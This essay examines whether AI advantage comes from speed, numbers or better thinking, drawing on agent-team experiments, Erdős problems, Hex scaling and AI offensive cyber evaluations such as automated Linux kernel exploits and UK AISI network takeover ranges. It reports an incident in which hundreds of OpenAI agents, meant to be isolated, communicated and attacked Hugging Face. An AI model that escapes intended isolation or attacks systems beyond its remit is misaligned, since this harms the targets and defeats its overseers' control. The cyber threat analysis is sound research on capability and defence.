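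Working together raises the mean score, while making separate attempts gives more chances at a score well above the mean. One huge team makes only one attempt, so it gets only the first benefit. A hundred separate agents get the most chances but start from a low mean. Ten teams of ten get both benefits, and they beat a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The model is approximate, since many of the scores did not follow a bell curve. It correctly predicted whether the teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

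The same experiments allow a rough comparison between adding agents and making them faster. On the network task, letting one agent work for 12 hours instead of six raised its average score by 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for six hours raised the score by 5.4 points. An agent that ran twice as fast could do 12 hours of work in six, so on this task doubling the number of agents would help far more than doubling their speed.

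All 12 tasks had an automatic scorer, so one good attempt was enough. Without a scorer, the teams would have had to choose among their own answers, and shared mistakes would have mattered more.

With a scorer, though, many weaker agents can sometimes replace a few stronger ones. On the proof-writing task, a single agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, beat a typical team of ten Qwen agents. But for the price of five Sol agents, Wang and colleagues could run eight such teams, and the best team scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best Sol agent. At equal cost, the Qwen teams won on four of the eight tasks where the comparison was possible.

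## Thinking better rather than faster or in greater numbers

*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's idea of a quality superintelligence, which could carry out intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice but wouldn't need to be better at the tasks they can already do. The gap would be like the one between people and other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand years to think would not work out quantum theory, and neither would a thousand chimpanzees. Bostrom also compares people who have a mental ability with people who lack it. For example, someone with severe face blindness may see every feature of a face clearly and still not recognise her own sister, however long she looks.

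In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman call quality superintelligence "not well defined". They guess that it would emerge once speed and parallelism pass some threshold. They also argue that humans are ahead of chimpanzees more because we pass on what we learn than because each of us is cleverer. In their example, Newton was no smarter than Archimedes but had more to build on because he lived later.

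They may well be right about Newton, but that doesn't mean the gap between humans and chimpanzees is only a matter of time or numbers. Chimpanzees have had millions of years and haven't accumulated a body of knowledge like ours, because the capacity to do so is one of the things they lack.

### A test for quality

A test can make the idea more definite. One system thinks better than another about a problem, and not just faster or in greater numbers, if it solves the problem and the weaker system still fails with more time and more copies. To run the test:

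1. give both systems the same budget, and check that only the stronger one succeeds;
2. give the weaker system ten times as long;
3. run ten copies of it, and count a success if any copy finds the answer;
4. if it still fails, try a factor of 100, then 1,000, until it succeeds or the money runs out.

A stronger system's advantage in quality on a given problem can be measured by how many times more time or copies a weaker system needs to match its result. If the weaker system can match it with ten times as much time, the better thinking is equivalent to a tenfold speed-up on that problem. The advantage has no equivalent in time or copies if the weaker system can't match the result however much of either it is given.

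A well-known puzzle shows the difference between thinking faster and thinking better. The task is to cover a chessboard exactly with 31 dominoes after removing two opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares. One solver tries different arrangements. Another notices that opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. A computer could also establish this by trying every arrangement, but on a board of 100 by 100 squares that would take far too long, and extra time would help the first solver only if it led her to a better idea. The colour argument takes no longer on the larger board.

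The test can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one. If a system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a problem, a trillion independent attempts would probably be enough, but ten or a thousand would almost certainly fail. The test's result therefore holds only up to the largest number of attempts anyone has made.

It also holds only for the problem in question. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for switching between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most human mental tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. A system could pass the test against every living mathematician and still be no better than a person at planning.

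### Whether quality is only speed and memory

A general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A cheap laptop can simulate a supercomputer, only very slowly. If thinking is computation, a person with enough paper and patience could work through every step of a superintelligence's reasoning. A difference in quality of thought would then be only a difference in speed and memory. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that once a system is universal in this sense, its limits come from its total resources and not from how sophisticated each part is.

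The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, takes this further in a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. The astronomer Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something that no automation could supply, he writes, "this is just another claim that the world is not explicable", which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

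One commenter on the passage objects that real brains have limited memory and nobody can wipe and reprogram them at will, so a limit on quantity also limits which ideas a person can hold. Another answers that people can create more memory whenever they need it. A third distinguishes computing from understanding, arguing that a small child could learn to carry out each logical operation in a piece of advanced physics without knowing what the operations were for. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Deutsch whether an adult who can't add up a bank deposit slip could have invented the theory of quantum computing.

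Even if Deutsch is right about all this, the equivalence can be useless in practice because searching can take too long. Suppose a proof takes a certain number of steps. At each step, a weaker thinker sees ten moves that look equally promising and a stronger one sees two, and in both cases exactly one is right. Neither can tell whether a sequence of moves works until it is complete, and both can check a thousand sequences per second.

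| Steps in the proof | Stronger thinker tries every sequence in | Weaker thinker tries every sequence in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 1 second | 116 days |
| 15 | 33 seconds | 32,000 years |
| 20 | 17 minutes | 3.2 billion years |

With ten times the speed, or ten copies dividing up the search, the weaker thinker can handle one more step. It would need 5^20, or about 95 trillion, copies to finish the 20-step proof in 17 minutes. The two thinkers are equivalent in Deutsch's sense, but nobody could ever use that equivalence.

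The result depends on the lack of feedback before the end. If both thinkers could tell after each step whether it was right, the weaker one would need at most 200 tries for the 20-step proof and the stronger one at most 40. Better judgement therefore helps far more on problems where progress can't be checked until the end.

Deutsch's claim is also about understanding an answer, whereas the test is about finding one. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, as Barak and Edelman note, but today's undergraduates can learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. People might be able to understand everything a superintelligence discovers, even if they would have needed centuries to discover it themselves. Being able to follow the explanation afterwards doesn't help much in a race to find a weakness before someone else repairs it.

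### The exchange rate in a board game

Researchers can measure how much search better judgement replaces. Andy Jones did so in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He used AlphaZero, a method from Google DeepMind. An AlphaZero program gets its strength both from its judgement of positions, which it improves by playing against itself during training, and from searching ahead through possible moves during a game.

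Jones found that training and search could replace each other at a steady rate in the game of Hex. A program trained with ten times as much computing needed only about a fifteenth of the search during play to be equally strong. At that rate, a program with a hundred times the training would need about 1/225 of the search. A Hex program with worse judgement can therefore catch up by thinking for longer, at least over the range he tested.

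This surprised him at first, because searching during a game seemed to take so much less computation than training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the program's play in every position it might meet. But a developer trains the program once, while the program has to search at every move, so training is the better use of computation if the program will play many games.

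Other work suggests that these relationships are fairly regular. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used Jones's results for programs that had a fixed amount of search in training and varying amounts during play, so any difference in strength came from the search during play. A formula fitted to part of the data predicted the rest well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Elo ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, as they had in Hex.

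Jones suggested a simple model that might explain the results. Each player draws random strategies in proportion to its computing, and the player with the best strategy wins. If one player draws ten strategies and the other draws one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the first player wins ten games out of eleven. In this model, ten times the computing multiplies the odds of winning by ten, which is a gain of 400 Elo points.

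But Hex may be unusually favourable to search, because its rules are simple, both players see the whole board, and the program can always determine who has won. Jones warned that such smooth results might not appear in other games. Outside games, the idea needed to solve a problem may not be among the candidates being searched.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, since nobody knows the answers. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of them, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, presented a trial based on 68 problems that Bloom had picked from the 652 still unsolved (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that each solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person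 had found it.

Five models attempted each of the 68 problems once, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

This partly meets the test for quality. Astra solved the same two problems ten times out of ten, at a cost of between $47 and $271. Sol's tokens cost about half as much as Astra's, so its $300 bought roughly two to twelve times as many tokens as Astra needed, and Sol still failed. But Sol had only one attempt at each problem. Nobody has reported giving it ten attempts or $3,000, so nobody knows whether it would have caught up.

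Some of the gap may also come from the difficulty of writing proofs in a form a computer can check, rather than of finding them. An AI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model could have had the right idea but reached its spending limit before finishing the Lean version.

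Adamczewski and Bloom did give Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. It solved three more problems.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, is probably the oldest question Erdős left open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest member of such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. People had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes, so the answer is no.

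The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000, so about eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. Counting the failures, the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom varied both the budgets and the agent's set-up between attempts, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of spending more.

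Astra did not solve most of the other problems. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, between two and five at each, and every attempt failed. If each attempt had had a 1.7 per cent chance of success, all 172 would have failed only about one time in twenty, so the average chance was probably lower. A few of the problems could still have had much better odds, because three attempts with a one-in-three chance of success will all fail about 30 per cent of the time.

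According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra had solved five of the 68 and repeatedly failed on 56, which leaves only seven others. At least five of the 12 new solutions were therefore to problems Astra had repeatedly failed to solve. These solutions would be good evidence of better thinking if they took about as much search as Astra's failed attempts, but not if they took thousands of times more.

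Running the same model repeatedly on the same problems shows how much extra copies help. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, an earlier set of hard mathematics problems with known answers. It concludes that another hundred attempts would not let GPT-5 solve many more of the problems. Even the combined runs of many models from that period would probably have left over 30 per cent unsolved. Such a ceiling can come from errors in the test as well as from a model's limits, because a correct solution is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, however many times the model tries.

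The evidence doesn't show a single rate at which more search can replace better thinking. In Hex, extra search replaced judgement at a steady rate. Teams of weaker Qwen agents beat a much stronger model at the same cost on half the tasks where Wang, Chen and colleagues could compare them. On the Erdős problems, spending more produced a few more solutions and then mostly failures. The missing experiment would give several models the same open problems at budgets of $300, $3,000 and $30,000 each.

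### Missing data and intractable problems

Better thinking can get more out of existing evidence. Astronomers had known for decades about irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used them to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

No amount of thinking can recover information that the evidence doesn't contain. If two explanations give the observed data exactly the same probability, the data can't favour either one, whoever does the reasoning. Evidence also limits how precise an estimate can be. Suppose a drug helps about half of the 100 patients in a trial. The margin of error on its success rate is about ten percentage points either way, and reducing it to one point would take nearly 10,000 patients. A brilliant statistician might find relevant evidence in older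 studies, but if there isn't any, somebody has to run the larger trial.

Other problems take too long to solve even when all the necessary information is available. Suppose the best known method for planning a schedule takes 2^n steps for n jobs. A computer that can manage a trillion steps can handle about 40 jobs, and one that is ten times as fast can handle about 43. A better thinker might find a method that takes only 1.1^n steps, and the original computer could then handle about 290. The new method helps far more than the faster computer, but each extra job still multiplies the number of steps.

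For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no fundamentally better method exists. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed in 1981 that computing perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. A superintelligence would face the same limit. But it wouldn't need to play perfectly to beat people, and approximate answers are often good enough for other problems too.

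In most practical cases there is no such proof, but people widely believe that nobody will find a fast method. One common assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, concerns a standard puzzle in which a solver has to satisfy many simple conditions at once. Under this hypothesis, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems produced in 2026. If one of them holds up, some problems that computer scientists considered intractable will turn out to be easier than they thought, though not necessarily easy. A method that takes 2^√n steps for n variables would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need 2^100 steps, which is too many for any computer.

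### Chaos and forecasting

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future. Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days. After t days, an initial error e₀ has become

error = e₀ × 2^(t/2)

If the forecast is useless once the error reaches 5°C, it lasts for 2 × log₂(5 / e₀) days.

| Initial error | Forecast lasts |
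|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 11.3 days |
| 0.01°C | 17.9 days |
| 0.001°C | 24.6 days |

With errors doubling every two days, each tenfold improvement in the precision of measurements extends the forecast by 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days. Doubling the original 11.3 days would require measurements 50 times as precise. A better thinker could improve the forecasting model or infer the present weather more accurately from the same instruments, but it couldn't change how quickly the errors grow.

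Real weather is probably harder to predict than this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms, so each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before.

### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman extend this argument from weather to business and politics. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but they expect its advantage to shrink the further ahead it plans. Beyond some point, even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They therefore think AI would be much better than people as an engineer but not as a chief executive. They also argue that a long-term planning AI would compete with people who have AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap further.

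Barak and Edelman argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, with IQs of around 145. As evidence that they do not, the pair cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of about 113. Doctors had scored higher, at about 118, but the executives earned three times as much.

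This is weak evidence. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter pointed out that if companies select for anything besides intelligence, the average intelligence of their executives will fall, even if more intelligence always helps. If success depends equally on nine unrelated traits, executives who are three standard deviations above average overall will average only one standard deviation above the mean on each trait (3 / √9). The Swedish scores are about what we would expect if intelligence were one useful trait among a dozen. They also don't show how well someone far outside the human range would do.

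The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to the use of chaos theory. Its standard results apply to systems that stay within bounds, such as the weather, where information about the starting point eventually disappears. But wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into a stable pattern, so an early advantage need not fade. One of the two authors replied that this growth is predictable and follows a fairly simple rule, while the rest of the future is noise in the long run.

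The reply works for forecasting but less well for planning, because a planner doesn't have to predict events in detail. A sailor can't forecast the wind for a whole voyage, but she can reach port by adjusting her sails every hour. A better sailor will usually get there sooner. Someone who steadily acquires money and allies will also be better off in most futures. Barak and Edelman are probably right that a ten-year plan full of moves and countermoves would fail however clever its author was, but a good planner wouldn't rely on one.

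Their argument is also little reassurance about tasks that take days or weeks. One commenter suggested that a superintelligence would avoid long plans and choose short ones where it had the advantage. The author who replied to Kosoy described hacking as a fairly well-specified task, because people can check whether a weakness is real and whether an attack on it works. By his and his co-author's reasoning, better thinking should help most with tasks of that kind.

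## Weaknesses in software

Software suits attackers who are faster, smarter or more numerous, because attempts take little effort, results are easy to check, and the same flaw exists on many machines. Someone who wants to break into a popular program can install a copy on her own computer and fail ten thousand times without anyone noticing. When an attempt works, she knows at once because it gives her control of the computer. She can then try the same attack on every other machine that runs the program, without going to each one in person.

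Many weak searchers can replace a strong one under these conditions, and a fast thinker rarely has to wait. But an attacker has to find a weakness, prepare a way to exploit it, gain access and act before others respond. In 2026 AI made rapid progress on the first two steps, but there is much less evidence about the other two.

### Finding flaws

Having many agents helps most with the first step, because separate agents can read a large program's many files at the same time with little coordination. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI tried this on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the search for flaws that would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it.

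The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of agents selected the roughly 7 per cent that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws in that code within 12 hours, or about one every 19 seconds. Other agents tried to reproduce each flaw on a test machine and wrote exploits for the most promising ones. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the system should prevent.

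| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced on a test machine | 1,724 |
| Exploits that gave full control | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Of these, repaired in the main version of Linux by the end of the ten-day project | 61 |
| Of these, with a repair at an earlier stage | 43 |

The run cost $1.21 million in computing, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. Cybernews' *OpenAI's agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI compared this with hacking contests, which have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a Linux flaw of this kind. Those prizes are 16 to 55 times as large, but a prize doesn't measure the cost of finding a flaw, and the $1,279 excludes pay for the researchers who reviewed the results.

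These are OpenAI's own figures for its own model, but a working exploit demonstrates harm, which makes it much better evidence than a warning that some code looks dangerous. Earlier in the year, as SecurityWeek reported, the company said that its Codex Security tool had scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and identified nearly 800 critical flaws and over 10,000 serious ones, but those labels are only predictions of harm. Exploits need checking too. In an early run on Linux, agents claimed 200 successes, but in 20 of those cases they had gained control through a different flaw from the one they were supposed to be testing.

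When searching is this fast, people become the bottleneck. At an hour each, checking the 2,308 possible flaws would take one researcher more than a working year. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying he had several hundred possible kernel flaws that he couldn't report because he hadn't yet confirmed them. He didn't want to send many false alarms to the programmers who maintain the kernel. LWN, a news site about Linux, describes those maintainers as already overburdened. In June, OpenAI launched a programme to help such maintainers, and its announcement, *Patch the Planet* (2026), says that "discovery alone does not protect users".

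Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anyone could have read the code in that time, but few people read old code line by line. Copies of a model can read all of it, so the discovery may owe as much to the number of copies as to better thinking.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

Quality makes a clearer difference to the second step, turning a flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic gave two of its models the same web browser flaws and asked them to write working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

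The stronger model had ninety times as many successes on these flaws, but an attacker who needs only one exploit could still use the weaker model and make a few hundred more attempts. If "several hundred" means 400, the weaker model's chance of success was 0.5 per cent per attempt, and 460 independent attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A computer can test each exploit automatically, so failed attempts use only computing time.

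Repeated attempts don't always succeed. According to Anthropic, as quoted by LWN, Mythos Preview searched the Linux kernel for flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine. The model found several, but even after several thousand scans it could not turn them into successful attacks, because the kernel has further layers of protection. OpenAI's later success with 948 flaws is consistent with this, since each of its exploits starts with an ordinary user's access to the machine.

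OpenAI's agents also seem to have found some new techniques. In a sample of 166 of their exploits, the company's researchers counted ten techniques that they had never seen and that outside specialists didn't recognise either. Their novelty is some evidence of quality, but it could also come from trying a great many combinations.

### Taking over a whole network

A real attack usually has to pass through several machines, so breaking into one is not enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, builds simulated company networks and instructs models to take them over. Taking over one of these networks, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

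AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results from April 2026. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished three times. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of its ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in three.

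Mythos Preview completed 1.4 times as many steps as Opus 4.6, but we can't calculate a ratio for finished attacks because Opus 4.6 finished none. The number of finished attacks matters more to an attacker who gains nothing from a partial one.

Small gains at each step compound over a long attack. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes 30 per cent of its attempts must succeed at each step 96.3 per cent of the time, since 0.963^32 is about 0.3. To finish 60 per cent, it needs 98.4 per cent. A gain of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the number of attacks it finishes. Each version made only ten attempts, though, so the improvement from April to May may be partly luck. If both versions really finished 45 per cent of their attempts, the later one would still finish at least three more than the earlier one about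 one time in eight.

Larger token budgets also helped. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more. AISI also runs a set of shorter tests, in which it normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time within that limit, and solved the sixth every time without it.

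AISI keeps the low limit because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. In February, using this limit, it estimated that the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then considerably exceeded that trend, but AISI can't say by how much because only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more.

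In December 2026 AISI published results for a much harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault.

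Sol performs well on short tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that Sol had an average success rate of 94 per cent on individual network attack tasks, compared with 100 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On finding and exploiting flaws, Sol scored 85 per cent and Astra 100 per cent. These gaps seem to have become the difference between always and never succeeding on a long task, as we would expect if errors accumulate. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. This looks like better thinking, although the evidence would be stronger if Sol still failed with ten times the budget.

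These tests provide little evidence about the third step, gaining access. The Last Ones starts with the attacker inside the network. AISI meant Zero Energy to be harder to enter, but a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. The models still had no passwords. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

Greater numbers can also help attackers gain access by letting them try many organisations until one turns out to be careless. An attacker who has a 1 per cent chance of getting into any given company has a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one of a hundred. This helps a thief who will take anyone's money, but not someone who wants a particular company's designs.

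### Acting before anyone responds

The fourth step depends on speed and avoiding detection. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalise models for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: AISI had disabled the models' misuse safeguards and one of the network's usual protections, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

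GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model was 2.8 times as fast, which could matter a great deal to a company whose security staff work office hours. A 15.4-hour attack that begins at 5 p.m. ends at 8:24 the next morning, while a 42.6-hour attack would fit only into a weekend. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, so all these attacks would fail if a night shift noticed the intruder within an hour and disconnected the affected machines.

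Irregular's evaluation suggests that models have improved much less at avoiding notice. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, and Sol scored 51. If we loosely treat Irregular's three scores as the chances of passing three stages of one attack, Astra would succeed 52 per cent of the time and Sol 41 per cent (0.94 × 0.85 × 0.51). Astra would be only 1.3 times as likely to succeed, despite its perfect scores on the other two stages.

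Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations have no such team, and Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack after which some of a British government department's online services were down for days.

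Large numbers of agents have also attacked a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

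### Exploitation time and repair time

Once a flaw becomes public, attackers race to exploit it before defenders fix it. Attackers had become much faster at this before AI could do much of the work. The security company Mandiant estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, found that attackers had begun using about 32 per cent of those it recorded in the first half of 2025 on or before the day the flaw became public. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at exploited flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as those that let staff connect from home. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

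These figures cover only the flaws that attackers exploited, a small minority of all published flaws. They also show that faster repair can't prevent every attack. If an attack begins before disclosure, even an instant repair comes too late for the first victims, though it can protect everyone else.

In ten days of the Linux project in 2026, AI agents built working exploits for 948 flaws, and maintainers repaired 61 of them, or 6 per cent. This comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit and repair before sending it, and they started with the most serious. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that about a third of the flaws were under public discussion, so other people may have found some of them before OpenAI did.

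Faster thinking by both attackers and defenders can leave software exposed for longer. Suppose that after a flaw becomes public, an attacker needs ten days to prepare an attack, while defenders need two days to write a repair and 18 more to test it and install it everywhere. Some systems are then exposed for ten days. If AI makes preparing the attack and writing the repair ten times as fast, but testing and installation still take 18 days, the attack is ready after one day and the repair is in place everywhere after 18.2 days. The period of exposure grows from ten days to about 17.

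| | Attack ready | Repair installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Day 10 | Day 20 | 10 |
| Preparation and writing are ten times faster | Day 1 | Day 18.2 | 17.2 |
| Testing and installation are ten times faster too | Day 1 | Day 2 | 1 |

In the second row, both sides gain the same factor of ten, but users are exposed for 72 per cent longer because the attacker spent most of the time thinking, while the defenders spent most of theirs on testing and installation. Speeding up those steps as well cuts the exposure to a tenth of the original. Haigh's advice to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" is therefore mainly a demand on organisations, since writing the repair was not the slow part in this example.

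### Whether defenders gain as much

There is a good case that defenders gain at least as much from AI as attackers do. Defenders can use the same models, and often better ones, since AI companies can restrict their strongest systems to people they trust. Developers also see new code first, so they can remove the flaws they find before any user is at risk, and once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can use it. OpenAI's agents wrote both an exploit and a repair for each of the 948 flaws. Genewein and colleagues expect that cheaper AI will lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, so it isn't obvious that either side will gain an advantage.

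A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps. Layers of protection defeated Mythos Preview's attempts on the Linux kernel this way, even though the underlying flaws were real. People often reply that an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender has to repair them all, but this is true only of the first step.

Much depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, defenders find and repair 900 of them, and attackers find 100. If the searches are independent, about ten of the flaws the attackers find will still be exploitable. If both sides use similar models that find the same flaws first, there may be none. Shared blind spots, which make a group of copies worse at searching, would then help the defenders. But if the attackers have a better model, their 100 could be exactly the 100 that the defenders missed.

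When people searched for flaws in software, different groups seldom found the same ones. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that after a year, outsiders had found only about 6 per cent of the flaws in one secret stockpile. Repairing the flaws that defenders found therefore did little to disarm anyone who held such a stockpile. AI could raise that figure considerably, because it can search a whole program quickly and cheaply. In the long run this would favour defenders, as long as they repair old flaws faster than programmers write new ones.

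A repair to software protects nobody until people install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Those machines were vulnerable because nobody had installed the repair, or because they ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer routinely supported.

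Linux has the same problem. A repair to the main version of the kernel has to pass through the companies that distribute Linux and the manufacturers that build it into their products before it reaches a phone or a hospital scanner. Some manufacturers stop sending updates after a few years. Once a repair is public, attackers can see where the flaw was. Cybernews quotes OpenAI's forecast that within a few years "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed". An attacker could then use an ordinary model, without a large search, to exploit the flaw before people install the repair.

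The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from one piece of software to another. A browser that updates itself within days, made by a company that can search its own code with the best models, should become harder to attack. A factory controller that can't restart without stopping production may stay exposed for months to flaws that AI has made easy to exploit. Haigh recommends disconnecting systems that are too old to monitor or repair effectively. Any organisation that can manage without the connection can do this without AI.

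## Weaknesses in biology and physical infrastructure

Testing an attack on a copy of a program takes seconds and costs almost nothing. An experiment on living cells can take a week, uses up materials, and may fail because of a handling mistake. Power grids are also hard to practise on, because no two are the same and they can't be copied like software. In both cases, the speed of progress depends largely on materials, equipment and physical access, however intelligent the attacker is.

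### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker, with everything else unchanged. It can be close to zero. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who used to work in biology, gave this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that people should think about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

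He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to build on earlier ones;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos;
- constraints from people, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials;
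- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Most of these constraints apply to an attacker as much as to a doctor. Constraints imposed by people are the exception, because someone planning mass harm won't wait for ethical approval, though suppliers and police may still stop them.

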